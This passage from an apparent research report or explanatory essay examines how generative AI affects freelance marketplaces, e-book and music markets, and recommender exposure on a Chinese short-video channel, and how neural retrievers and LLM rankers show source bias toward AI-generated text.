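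Post counts suggest that freelancers lose work mainly because clients post fewer jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found that the number of applicants per post rose by about 22% for substitutable skills, relative to the comparison group. Total applications did not rise, so the increase came from fewer posts. Clients' stated budgets did not change significantly.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines this change from the buyers' side, using payment records from thousands of firms that are customers of Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Among firms that had bought freelance work in early 2022, the share of total spending that went to marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used these marketplaces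 in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Some of that fall would have happened without AI. Stevens selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and a firm that needed a website then may not need another one. The sample did not add new customers to replace those that left. Total spending on the marketplaces did not start to shrink until the third quarter of 2024, so for much of the period the marketplaces' share fell because the firms were spending more on other things.

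Stevens's comparison between firms is more informative. Firms that had relied most on freelancers cut their spending on them the most, and added about $0.03 of AI spending for every $1 they cut. For moderately reliant firms, the figure was $0.30. The most reliant firms had been spending unusually large amounts in late 2021, so some of their later decline may be a return to normal. He also could not see how much staff time firms spent using the AI tools.

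If AI can replace a freelancer for a few cents on the dollar, ranking freelancers better will win back few of the clients who switch. Suppose clients would have posted 1,000 writing jobs in a month without ChatGPT, and 24% of those posts disappear, leaving 760. In a simulation in *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), employers who could no longer learn anything from written proposals hired for 1.5% fewer of the jobs they posted. If every post normally led to a hire, about 11 of the 760 jobs would go unfilled. A ranking that restored all the lost information would recover those 11 jobs, but not the 240 that were never posted. The two percentages come from different platforms and kinds of work, so the example only gives a sense of scale.

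### AI-written bids

On Pixiv and the stock-image marketplace, AI pictures compete with human ones for the same places on a page. A freelance marketplace ranks people, so the closest equivalent there is a list of bids written with the help of AI.

Freelancer.com is a good test case because it launched its own proposal-writing tool, the AI Bid Writer, in April 2023. The tool generates a proposal tailored to the job in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5.8 million bids for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The average job drew 50.8 bids. After the launch, freelancers wrote 16.8% of all proposals with the tool, and most sent the result with little or no editing. Employers could not see who had used it.

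Before the tool launched, proposals that addressed the details of the job were more likely to get a callback (a private conversation with the employer). Afterwards, that link weakened by 52%, even for proposals written without the tool. The correlation between callbacks and freelancers' reputation scores rose by 22%.

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on the same site, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored than average raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took time, and able freelancers found the effort more worthwhile, so a careful proposal was a sign of ability. Once anyone could produce one in seconds, employers could no longer learn much about a freelancer's ability from it.

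The two economists then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Abler freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they won fewer jobs when bidders could compete only on price. The simulation removes that information completely, whereas in the real market proposals only became less informative. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages in the first five months after the tool's launch.

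Ranking matters here because Freelancer.com sorts bids by reputation score, which reflects the number and quality of a freelancer's past reviews. Cui and colleagues interpret the stronger link between reputation and callbacks as employers relying more on a signal that is harder to fake. The default order could produce the same pattern, because an employer who stops reading 50 similar proposals and contacts the first few freelancers listed will also favour high scores. Either way, newcomers are at a disadvantage because they have no reviews yet.

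Reputation is also a poor substitute for the lost signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that freelancers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Siddiq and Zhang find that reputation had come to matter less in AI-exposed job categories on Upwork by 2026, the opposite of the shift Cui and colleagues found. The results are compatible because Cui and colleagues looked at callbacks on one site over a few months, while Siddiq and Zhang compared job categories over several years. Siddiq and Zhang could not see the order in which Upwork showed freelancers to clients, but they suggest that platforms may need to revise ranking systems trained on older hiring data.

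Freelancer.com supplied the data for both studies of its bids. Cui and colleagues say that the company reviewed their draft only for confidential information and had no influence on the findings. It does have a commercial interest, because it earns money from subscriptions that add bids. It offers the Bid Writer only to members on its Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or higher tiers, and Plus members can send 100 bids a month, compared with six for free members.

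Latif (*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, 2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20, and they described increasing competition. The sample is too small to measure how much of that comes from AI-written bids and how much from having fewer jobs to bid on.

Down-ranking AI-written bids would be a clumsy remedy. The platform can identify freelancers who used its own AI tool, but not those who pasted in a proposal from ChatGPT, so freelancers would switch tools. Down-ranking would also penalise a good programmer who writes poor English and uses AI only for the proposal, even though the client is buying the program.

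Time spent on a bid, which the platform can measure but clients cannot see, could be a better basis for ranking. Among freelancers who used the Bid Writer, those who spent longer editing the draft were more likely to get an offer. But if the platform ranked bids by editing time, freelancers would soon learn to leave the page open longer before submitting.

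## Do readers and listeners gain from AI-generated books and music?

Readers and listeners can gain from AI-generated content they enjoy, such as a cheap travel guide or a passable thriller, even while the people it competes with lose income. The best evidence comes from two large studies of Amazon e-books that seem to conflict: one finds that readers gained and established authors kept publishing, and the other finds that human novels now earn less. The evidence on music is thinner and comes mostly from one streaming company.

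### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books by searching Amazon's catalogue month by month. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Growth was fastest in non-fiction. Travel books had nine times as many releases in their busiest month of 2025 as in their busiest month of 2022, while general literature and fiction grew by only 30%.

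Amazon said its internal metrics did not show growth on this scale but would not share its figures, according to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026). Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of self-published US titles rose 43.5% between 2022 and 2025. That count relies on ISBNs, the book trade's identification numbers, which many Kindle authors never obtain.

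To find out how many of the new books contained AI text, the two economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through a commercial detector called Pangram. They classed a book as AI if the detector flagged any of the preview as machine-written. Some of these books are probably AI-assisted, but the detector classified about 95% of previews as entirely human or entirely AI.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | New e-books without AI text | Estimated gain to readers from AI books |
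|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0 | 1.29 million | none |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

The fourth column follows from the second and third. The number of books without AI text stayed fairly steady, so nearly all the growth came from books with AI text.

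Readers used the AI books much less than human ones. Within the same category and release month, AI books drew 61% fewer ratings and scored 0.2 stars lower on average. The average quality of new books therefore fell, if quality means how many people use a book and how well they rate it. But readers choose among books, and a much larger selection can include more good ones even if the typical book is worse. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before, but lower-ranked books were better.

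### How the model reaches 7%

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. A reader who would have paid $8 for a novel and gets it for $3 has a surplus of $5. Nobody can observe what readers would have paid, so Reimers and Waldfogel infer the value of books from readers' choices.

They start from the number of ratings each book had received by April 2026, because Amazon does not publish sales. They scale each count up to what it would be six years after release and treat the result as copies sold. A nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products or buy none of them, then turns each book's market share into a number δ for its appeal. The surplus from a set of books is proportional to

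ln(1 + D^(1−σ)), where D = Σ exp(δⱼ / (1−σ))

The sum runs over all the books j in the set. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely books substitute for one another. If σ is near 1, a new book takes almost all its readers from other books, while if it is near 0, most of its readers would otherwise have bought nothing. The economists take a value of 0.443 from their own earlier research on book reviews. They calculate the surplus from a year's new books with and without the AI books. For 2025, it is 7.23% higher with them.

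The formula also gives an estimate of AI books' share of copies sold, a, from the gain. The model assumes a large market, with ten possible purchases a year for every US resident. Because new books fill only a small part of it, the gain is close to (1 − a)^−(1−σ) − 1. A gain of 7.2% implies that AI books, which were 53% of releases in 2025, made up only about 12% of estimated sales.

Of every 100 copies sold of 2025's new books, about 88 were of human books and 12 of AI books. The same model predicts about 93 sales without AI books, all of human books. AI books therefore added about seven sales and took about five from human authors, who lost roughly 5% of their sales. That loss would be about 3% with σ at 0.25 and 9% with σ at 0.75. Readers would gain 9.8% in the first case and 3.2% in the second, because a new book adds less the more it replaces another.

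NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the study, which used a different method, put the gain at about 5% by comparing books from 2023–25 with books from 2020–22. If the number of releases had stayed the same while average quality fell, surplus would have dropped by 13%.

### What the 7% leaves out

The 7% gain applies only to the value readers get from books released in 2025. Readers also buy older books, so the gain is a smaller share of the value they get from all their reading.

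The model also cannot capture harm from having too many books. Every added title increases the sum D, so the estimated surplus can only rise, even if a reader spends twenty minutes sorting through worthless guides to find a useful one. Goldberg and Lam's model of stock images allows for this congestion. Star ratings and rankings save readers some of that effort, and Reimers and Waldfogel mention ratings as one way to navigate the larger catalogue.

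Sales are a less reliable measure of readers' gains when buyers don't know what they are getting. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not tell customers. Someone who would have refused an AI-written biography may buy one unknowingly, and the model counts that purchase as a sign that the book appealed to them.

The comparison also assumes that none of the AI books would exist without AI. Some of their authors would probably have written a book anyway, perhaps more slowly, which would make the true gain smaller. The 2025 estimate depends most on how ratings are scaled, since a book from December 2025 had been on sale for only four months. For a book's later years, the economists use growth rates from titles published before ChatGPT. If AI books go out of fashion faster than those did, the 7% is too high.

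### Established authors kept publishing

Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether AI books drove out existing authors. They collected every title from 2008 to 2025 in eight small categories, including world history and sports biography, and followed authors whose first book came out between 2010 and 2022. After adjusting for career stage, they found that these authors' output was stable until mid-2023 and rose above its earlier level from 2024.

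Established authors' total output rose, whereas human output on the image platforms fell. Part of the increase comes from AI. About 10% of established authors' books from 2023 to 2025 contained AI text, compared with more than 40% of newcomers' books. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), a retitled version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, reports that established authors' output without AI stayed stable.

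The study counts books, so it measures only one form of displacement. It does not capture lost income, which can occur when an author publishes as much as before but earns less from each title.

### Novels and their earnings

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, measured earnings directly, using daily sales and prices from one of the five largest publishers. They randomly sampled 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and grouped the books by whether they had no AI text, light AI text (up to 25% of passages) or substantial AI text (more than 25%). None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

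The next table covers sales before publication and in the first 90 days after it.

| | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Over the period these averages cover, books with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the 25 best-selling sampled books in each genre, and by the end of the period, 31% of new entries to those lists had substantial AI text.

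Their most striking figures on market growth are hard to interpret because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts nearly empty. The number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 9-fold. But even with constant releases, the total number of books in the sample would have grown 13-fold in those 13 quarters, and revenue per title would have fallen somewhat as old titles that sell a copy now and then accumulated.

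Revenue in the launch period is a better measure because it allows a fair comparison of early and late releases. Average launch revenue for books without AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Weak AI books could not have pulled down these averages, because the comparison excludes them.

Something else that hurt novels in those years, such as weaker demand, could still be the cause. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that revenue per human book rose by 35% in the one exception, the combined genre of fantasy, supernatural and horror, which AI reached latest and least. That is suggestive, but it is one group of genres, and its readership could have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers describe their comparisons as observational.

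The study also found that human books' lead over AI books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown book, which may help AI titles. The sales data do not separate borrowing from buying, so the study cannot test this.

### How far do the two studies disagree?

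Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books make up about 12% of sales, and so do Chakrabarty and colleagues, although the two studies use different books, periods and definitions. The first covers every kind of e-book released in 2025, and the second covers novels over more than three years.

The gap between 53% and 20% of the catalogue mostly reflects how each team chose its books. Chakrabarty and colleagues dropped titles that never rose above about 1.5 millionth place in Amazon's sales ranking, which removed listings with almost no sales. They studied fiction, where AI use is less common than in travel or computing, and pooled 2025 with earlier years, when AI text was rarer. Their study counts a novel with a few AI passages as light AI text, while the other usually counts it as human because it classifies books only by their previews. Both teams used Pangram, so any systematic error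 in it would affect both results.

The findings on human authors are also partly compatible, since output can stay steady while revenue per book falls. The nested logit model itself implies that AI books took about 5% of human books' sales.

Reimers and Waldfogel find that the use of human-written books stayed roughly constant through 2025, but Chakrabarty and colleagues find that their launch revenue fell. One possible reason is that genre fiction fared worse than other books. The studies also use different measures. The first averages the logarithm of ratings, which gives weight to ordinary books, while the second averages dollars, which a few bestsellers dominate. A fall in the earnings of successful novels could therefore lower the second measure a lot and barely change the first. Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same books.

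### A narrowing gap

In the eight small categories, Reimers and Waldfogel found that a typical AI book attracted 89% fewer ratings than a human one in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. Most of this gap arose because authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI. When they compared books by the same author, the AI books attracted 35% fewer ratings than the human ones in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025.

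They attribute the second improvement to better technology, because authors did not do significantly better with each further AI book. But the change from 35% to 29% is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either figure. The evidence that AI books as a group caught up is much stronger than the evidence that AI now does less damage to a given author's work. If better authors took up AI, AI books as a group would improve even if AI did just as much damage to each author's work as before.

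Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that human novels' lead in revenue per book narrowed, but this was because human novels earned less. Neither sample includes books released after March 2026, so both offer little evidence about writing by the newest models.

### AI music on Deezer

Deezer, a Paris-based streaming service, has run its own detector for fully AI-generated tracks since the start of 2025. The table draws on The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026), DPA's *Almost half of all songs uploaded on Deezer are 'fully AI-generated'* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

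| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 (peak) | 90,000 | just over 50% | 90,000 |

As with books, AI music added to a fairly constant amount of human work. The number of AI tracks has since levelled off. In its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer reports nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day in October 2026, making up more than 50% of the daily total only on peak days.

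People hardly listen to AI-generated tracks on Deezer. Wendel reports that these tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In streaming fraud, uploaders use automated accounts to play their tracks and collect royalties. If 85% of the plays were fake, real people's listening to AI tracks made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

The 1% to 3% figure is an imperfect measure of demand, because Deezer keeps tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026 it had done this to more than 42 million tracks. A song that the recommender never suggests will have few listeners even if many people would like it. Deezer attributes the low figure to its own measures, in a statement that appears in NE Herald's *Shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI generated*.

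Comparing AI tracks' half of uploads with their 1% to 3% of streams also exaggerates how unpopular they are, because uploads are all new while streams include decades of older songs. The book studies avoid this problem by comparing new titles with other new titles. Amazon also sells AI books alongside other books without telling customers which they are, so the 12% of book sales and the 1% to 3% of streams come from very different conditions.

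Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Such tracks could still be rare. If each saved song had one chance in 1,200 of being AI-generated, 57% of people with 1,000 saved songs would have at least one. The figure shows that AI music reaches ordinary listeners on other services, but not that they spend much time listening to it or chose it knowing it was AI-generated.

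### Who gains and who loses

Readers have probably gained a little from AI books, mainly readers who want something specific and cheap. AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample cost $7.94 on average, while human ones cost $16.46. There is no comparable estimate for music. Listeners may gain from AI songs on services that recommend them, but Deezer's data cannot show how much.

Some producers have earned a lot from AI books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers spent $1.7 million, before Amazon's commission, within a year on eight AI books published under one author name. The highest-earning AI book took in $643,000 on about 80,000 sales. Most AI books earn little, but producers can make up for that by publishing many. The researchers cite press reports of one author who released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250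 per book.

Human novelists in the genres with the most AI books are the clearest losers. Musicians on Deezer seem to have lost few listeners directly to AI tracks so far, and the company excludes fraudulent plays from royalty payments. Services that detect less fraud may pay some royalties to people who use bots to generate plays.

It is harder to tell whether established authors as a group gain or lose, because neither book study tracks an author's total income. If an author publishes 20% more books and each earns 20% less, the author does 20% more work for 4% less income.

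## What do recommenders do with AI-generated content when no rule mentions it?

A recommender with no rule about AI can give AI-generated and human items very different exposure, because it ranks by predicted response and users respond to them differently. The most detailed measurements come from a Chinese video app, where AI videos got far less exposure than comparable human ones. People who made AI videos still reached about as many viewers in total as those who made human ones, because they posted more.

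### One channel of a Chinese video app

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied data from June 2024 to May 2025 on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. They don't name it, but some of them work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and they cite Kuaishou for the platform's spending on AI. All the data come from one channel, Local Life, a name Chinese apps generally use for restaurants, shops and other local services. In early 2024 the platform gave the channel's creators its own AI video tool. About 35% of active creators used it, and its videos made up roughly 30% of uploads.

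The researchers started with 10,763 creators who first used the tool in late March 2025 and tried to match each with a similar creator who never used it. Matched creators had the same city, content category and brand tier, and a similar record of followers, uploads and plays. The researchers then compared the output of the resulting 2,497 pairs over April and May. They also paired individual views of AI videos with views of human videos, and then paired the videos themselves.

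| What they compared | Matched pairs | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| Videos posted per creator in two months | 2,497 | 4 more |
| Total views per creator | 2,497 | No typical difference |
| Share of views that passed the platform's minimum watch time | 47,288 | 7.6 percentage points lower |
| Share of views that reached the end | 47,288 | 2.7 percentage points lower |
| Times the recommender showed a video in its first 31 days | 178,854 | 59 fewer |
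| Days to reach 90% of that exposure | 178,854 | 2 fewer |

The figures for output, total views and exposure are typical differences between pairs, similar to a median. In a regression on the same creators, the AI group posted about 74% more videos. Since total views were about equal, each of the AI group's videos got roughly 40% to 50% fewer views.

The tool may not have caused all of the extra output. In the two weeks before the adoption window, the AI group already averaged 7.2 videos per creator, against 6.0 in the other group, so some of its creators seem to have been speeding up anyway. The AI group also got a substantial part of its views from videos made without the tool, though its creators made fewer of these than creators in the other group did.

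The minimum watch time is seven seconds, or the whole video if it is shorter than that. AI videos averaged 21 seconds and human videos 41. Shorter videos are easier to finish, so the lower completion rate for AI videos probably understates how much viewers preferred human ones. However, the matched views come mostly from light users, and heavy users might respond differently.

Shi and colleagues estimate by regression that a typical AI video got about one-sixth of the exposure of its paired human video. This gap is much wider than the gap in watch rates, probably because ranking magnifies small differences in score. They describe the ranking as based on users' interactions with videos and mention no penalty for AI. However, they cannot rule out a hidden penalty or a model that learned to use the tool's label, either of which would produce the same pattern.

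The study's labelling is weak because it counts a video as AI-generated only if it came from the platform's own tool. The researchers ran a commercial detector on a small sample, and it flagged 69% of the labelled videos and 24% of the unlabelled ones. If the detector misses AI videos equally often in both groups and never flags a human one, about 35% of the videos the study treats as human were AI-generated. This would probably make AI-generated and human videos look more alike than they are.

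### Supply against preference

Shi and colleagues summarise the tension between how many AI videos creators upload and how much viewers like them in an index:

SoPI = ln(S / P)

S is the supply of AI videos relative to human ones, and P is viewers' preference for AI videos relative to human ones, measured by the share of views that pass the minimum watch time. The index is ln(S/P), so a day with S at 0.6 and P at 0.35 has an index of 0.54. In April and May 2025, S was between about 0.55 and 0.70 and P between 0.30 and 0.40. On most days the index exceeded 0.41, meaning S was more than 1.5 times P.

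The index can track changes on one platform over time, but its level is hard to interpret because S and P measure different things. Suppose a platform has twice as many AI videos as human ones and viewers like both equally. Its index is ln(2), or 0.69, which is higher than on the sample day above, even though viewers lose nothing by seeing an AI video.

The researchers also tracked supply (S), preference (P) and exposure daily for a year. With preference held constant, a 0.1 rise in S was associated with a fall of about 0.09 in the median exposure of AI videos relative to human ones. With supply held constant, a 0.1 rise in P was associated with a rise of about 0.27 in relative exposure. Increases in AI uploads also helped to predict lower exposure for new AI videos a few days later, and the share of new AI videos that got ten views or fewer grew.

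Shi and colleagues interpret this as the algorithm restraining AI videos as they multiply. Crowding could have the same effect, since more uploads have to share a limited number of views, but it doesn't easily explain why the researchers found no such pattern for human uploads.

The platform used two ranking methods, one based on each user's own feedback and the other on feedback from all users. Among 4,735 matched pairs of users, AI videos' share of exposure was about two percentage points higher under individual feedback. The likely reason is that a population-based ranker drops a video for everyone once most people skip it, while an individual one can keep showing AI videos to the few who watch them. If so, the weaker suppression under individual feedback may partly reflect better service to people who like AI videos.

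### Why volume still pays

As a group, makers of AI videos gained few views by posting more. Shi and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in AI uploads was associated with 1% to 2% more views for AI videos, while the same increase in human uploads was associated with 5% to 7% more views for human videos. They call the AI estimates significant in the text, but the confidence intervals include zero.

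Each creator has a reason to post more AI videos, even though doing so does little for creators as a group. Suppose 1,000 people each post ten AI videos and share 100,000 views equally, so each gets 100. If all of them double their output, total views rise by about 12% at the estimated rate, and each person gets about 112. If only one of them doubles, that person gets almost 200, and the others each lose a fraction of a view.

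Faster production strengthens that reason. Zou and Xu (2026) report in *After One-Click Video* that an animated five-minute science video used to take Zou's own video business five days. With a model that writes code to draw the frames, the team makes three to five a day and still checks each one, so it can make 15 to 25 videos in the time one used to take. If each got one-sixth of the exposure, as on the Chinese channel, their total exposure would still be about 2.5 to 4 times that of the single video. The two settings differ, so this is only a rough guide to how heavily a recommender would have to suppress each video before mass production stopped increasing total exposure.

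### Trial exposure

A new upload has no viewing history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. To learn whether people like it, the recommender shows it to a small group and measures their response. Zou and Xu describe a version, with illustrative numbers, in which a video first goes to about 100 people. If it does better than similar videos, it goes to about 500 and then to larger groups. Otherwise, the recommender stops showing it to new groups.

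Suppose a platform gets 1,000 human uploads a day and divides 100,000 trial views equally among them, so each gets 100. If 800 AI uploads a day join them, each upload gets about 56 trial views, and the human share falls from 100% to about 56% (1,000 of 1,800) before any user has expressed a preference. On the Chinese channel, where AI uploads were 55% to 70% as numerous as human ones, an equal split would have given human videos 59% to 65% of trial views.

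Fewer trial views also make the test less reliable. With 56 viewers instead of 100, the random error in a video's measured completion rate grows by about a third, so more good videos fail and more poor ones pass by chance. The platform could keep 100 trial views for each upload, but users would spend 80% more time on untested videos.

When good videos become rare, even a fairly accurate test passes far more mediocre videos than good ones. Zou and Xu give an example in which 90% of good videos pass and 10% of mediocre ones do. If 5% of uploads are good, about 32% of the videos that pass are good. If 0.05% of uploads are good, that share falls below 0.5%.

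Zou and Xu also built a toy model with three rounds of trial viewing, a fixed number of trial views and 5% good uploads at the start. With up to three times as many uploads, almost everything that reached the top round was good. With ten times as many, only 12% was. These results assume that every added upload is mediocre, but even if good uploads grew just as fast, only about 10% of the top round would be good with a hundred times as many uploads. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled single parameters, the point at which good videos fell below half of the top round ranged from three to 40 times the original number of uploads.

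Actual growth has mostly stayed below that range. The AI tool's videos raised total uploads on the Chinese channel to about 1.6 or 1.7 times the number of human uploads, and AI tracks have roughly doubled daily uploads on Deezer. But if producers design their videos to do well in the trial, for example with a striking first three seconds, the model fails much sooner, with good videos making up only 7% of the top round at three times the original uploads.

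The model leaves out other information platforms have, such as how a creator's earlier uploads performed. Using it would reduce the number of trial views needed, but it would favour established accounts over newcomers, including human newcomers. Zou and Xu expect platforms to do this by protecting accounts that have already proved they attract advertising.

Sharing trial exposure equally per upload is also a design choice. If the 800 AI uploads came from 80 accounts and the 1,000 human ones from 500, an equal split per account would give human creators 86% of the trial exposure. This rule wouldn't need to mention AI, although mass producers could respond by opening more accounts. In the video platform simulated in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024), AI's share of views rose most when AI accounts posted more often or had an advantage in the recommendations.

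### Do machine rankers favour machine-made items?

On the Chinese channel, the recommender learned from viewers, who preferred human videos. A ranker that judges the content itself could instead rank AI-generated work higher. Researchers first noticed this bias in search engines.

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the language models Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning. They then mixed the originals with the copies and ran searches. Neural retrievers, which turn texts into lists of numbers and compare them with the query, tended to rank the AI copies higher, an effect the researchers called source bias. The bias was stronger in re-rankers, the models that reorder the first results. Because the substance of every copy came from a person, the experiment measures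 a preference for AI wording and does not test ideas or facts that a model came up with.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They tested a retriever called Contriever on scientific abstracts. Before it was trained on examples of relevant results, its top result was a relevant human text in 28% of searches and a relevant AI copy in 23%. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches with passages that people have marked as relevant, the figures were 24% and 31%.

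*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained on relevance judgments of this kind favoured AI text on every collection, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results.

Some researchers argue that retrievers learn from their training examples to treat writing style as a sign of relevance. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use more specific words than the rest of the collection, and AI text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever that learns to favor this style will also favor AI text.

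*Perplexity Trap* (2025) offered an earlier explanation, that retrievers overrate text that a language model finds easy to predict. Predictability alone now seems to explain little. Huang, Bi and colleagues found that its correlation with ranking scores was 0.02 to 0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it agreed with relevance hardly better than chance.

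If training causes the bias, engineers can reduce it. Huang, Bi and colleagues did so by balancing the style of the training examples, and separately by removing the part of a text's numerical representation that carried the shortcut.

Older keyword search, which counts matching words, does not consistently favour human or AI text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that it favoured human documents when people wrote the queries and AI documents when GPT-4 had rephrased them. Keyword search could therefore start to favour AI text just because more people use AI assistants to search.

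### Images, video and language models as rankers

Source bias also appears outside text. According to *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023), models that match pictures to written queries tend to rank AI images higher than real ones, even when the AI images are no more relevant. Adding AI images to the training data made the bias worse. That could start a cycle in which AI images get more exposure, so more of them enter the next round of training data.

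The results for video are more mixed. *Generative Ghost* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested three search models on a mix of 1,000 real videos and AI versions of them made with several methods. In one test, ALPRO put the right AI video first in 22.6% of searches and the right real one first in 10.1%. In another, with a different video generator, InternVideo put the real video first more often (27.4% against 22.5%). A measure designed for the study, which corrects for AI videos being easier to match to their captions, showed a smaller bias that sometimes disappeared.

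Retraining InternVideo to prefer real videos overcorrected its source bias. The retrained model never ranked the AI version first in 1,000 searches, and the median position of AI videos in that test fell from 4th to 224th. The AI videos were meant to match the same captions as the real ones, so the model was close to excluding content by origin. A platform trying to remove source bias could therefore accidentally introduce a strict rule based on origin.

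Language models can also rank items by reading the candidates and choosing among them. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models mostly chose the AI-written one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the final data and found that the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of trials, while human judges chose them in 36%. It is therefore hard to argue that the models simply recognised better writing, at least if better means what those judges preferred.

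Žatuchin found no clear sign that a model favours its own text over other models' text. The estimated preference was about two percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. So a seller who polishes a description with any leading chatbot may gain an advantage with all of them. The order of the options also mattered. The first-listed description won between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the text, so the researchers had to show each pair in both orders.

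Some tests don't find this preference for AI-generated text. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that graded documents for relevance gave AI-rewritten versions slightly lower grades than the originals. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can favour sources explicitly marked as human-written when citing sources for their answers. The result probably depends on whether the model is comparing, grading or citing texts, and on whether it is told who wrote them.

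Language models used as feed recommenders also favor certain kinds of posts. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found that when models were given a neutral instruction, posts about news and social concerns were 27.6 percentage points more common among the posts they picked than among those they passed over. The models also tended to choose longer posts. Someone who generates posts in bulk can match these preferences more easily than a person who writes about their day.

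None of these experiments measured a live feed, where viewers can skip an item and lower its score. The preference would matter most for new uploads, because they have no viewing history and the recommender has to rely more on their content. This preference could determine which of them get a good trial audience. *Source Echo Chamber* (2024) also warns of a longer feedback loop, in which AI items enter the pool of candidates, then users' histories, and then the data that trains the next recommender.

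### Is neutral ranking neutral in effect?

A recommender with no rule about AI treats two items with the same score the same way, but it can still favour AI or human work overall. If every upload gets equal trial exposure, whoever uploads most gets the most exposure. Models that judge content may favour AI style, depending on their training data. Viewers' responses push the other way where viewers prefer human work.

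On the Chinese channel, viewers' responses kept the exposure of each AI video low, but creators using AI still matched other creators' total audience. Those responses protect human creators only as long as viewers notice and care about the difference between AI and human videos. If AI videos became as watchable as human ones, the same ranker would divide exposure roughly in proportion to uploads, and the 800 AI uploads in the example above would get about 44% of it. If total viewing stayed the same, human creators would lose nearly half of their exposure even if no viewer preferred AI videos.

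## What rules have platforms and lawmakers adopted?

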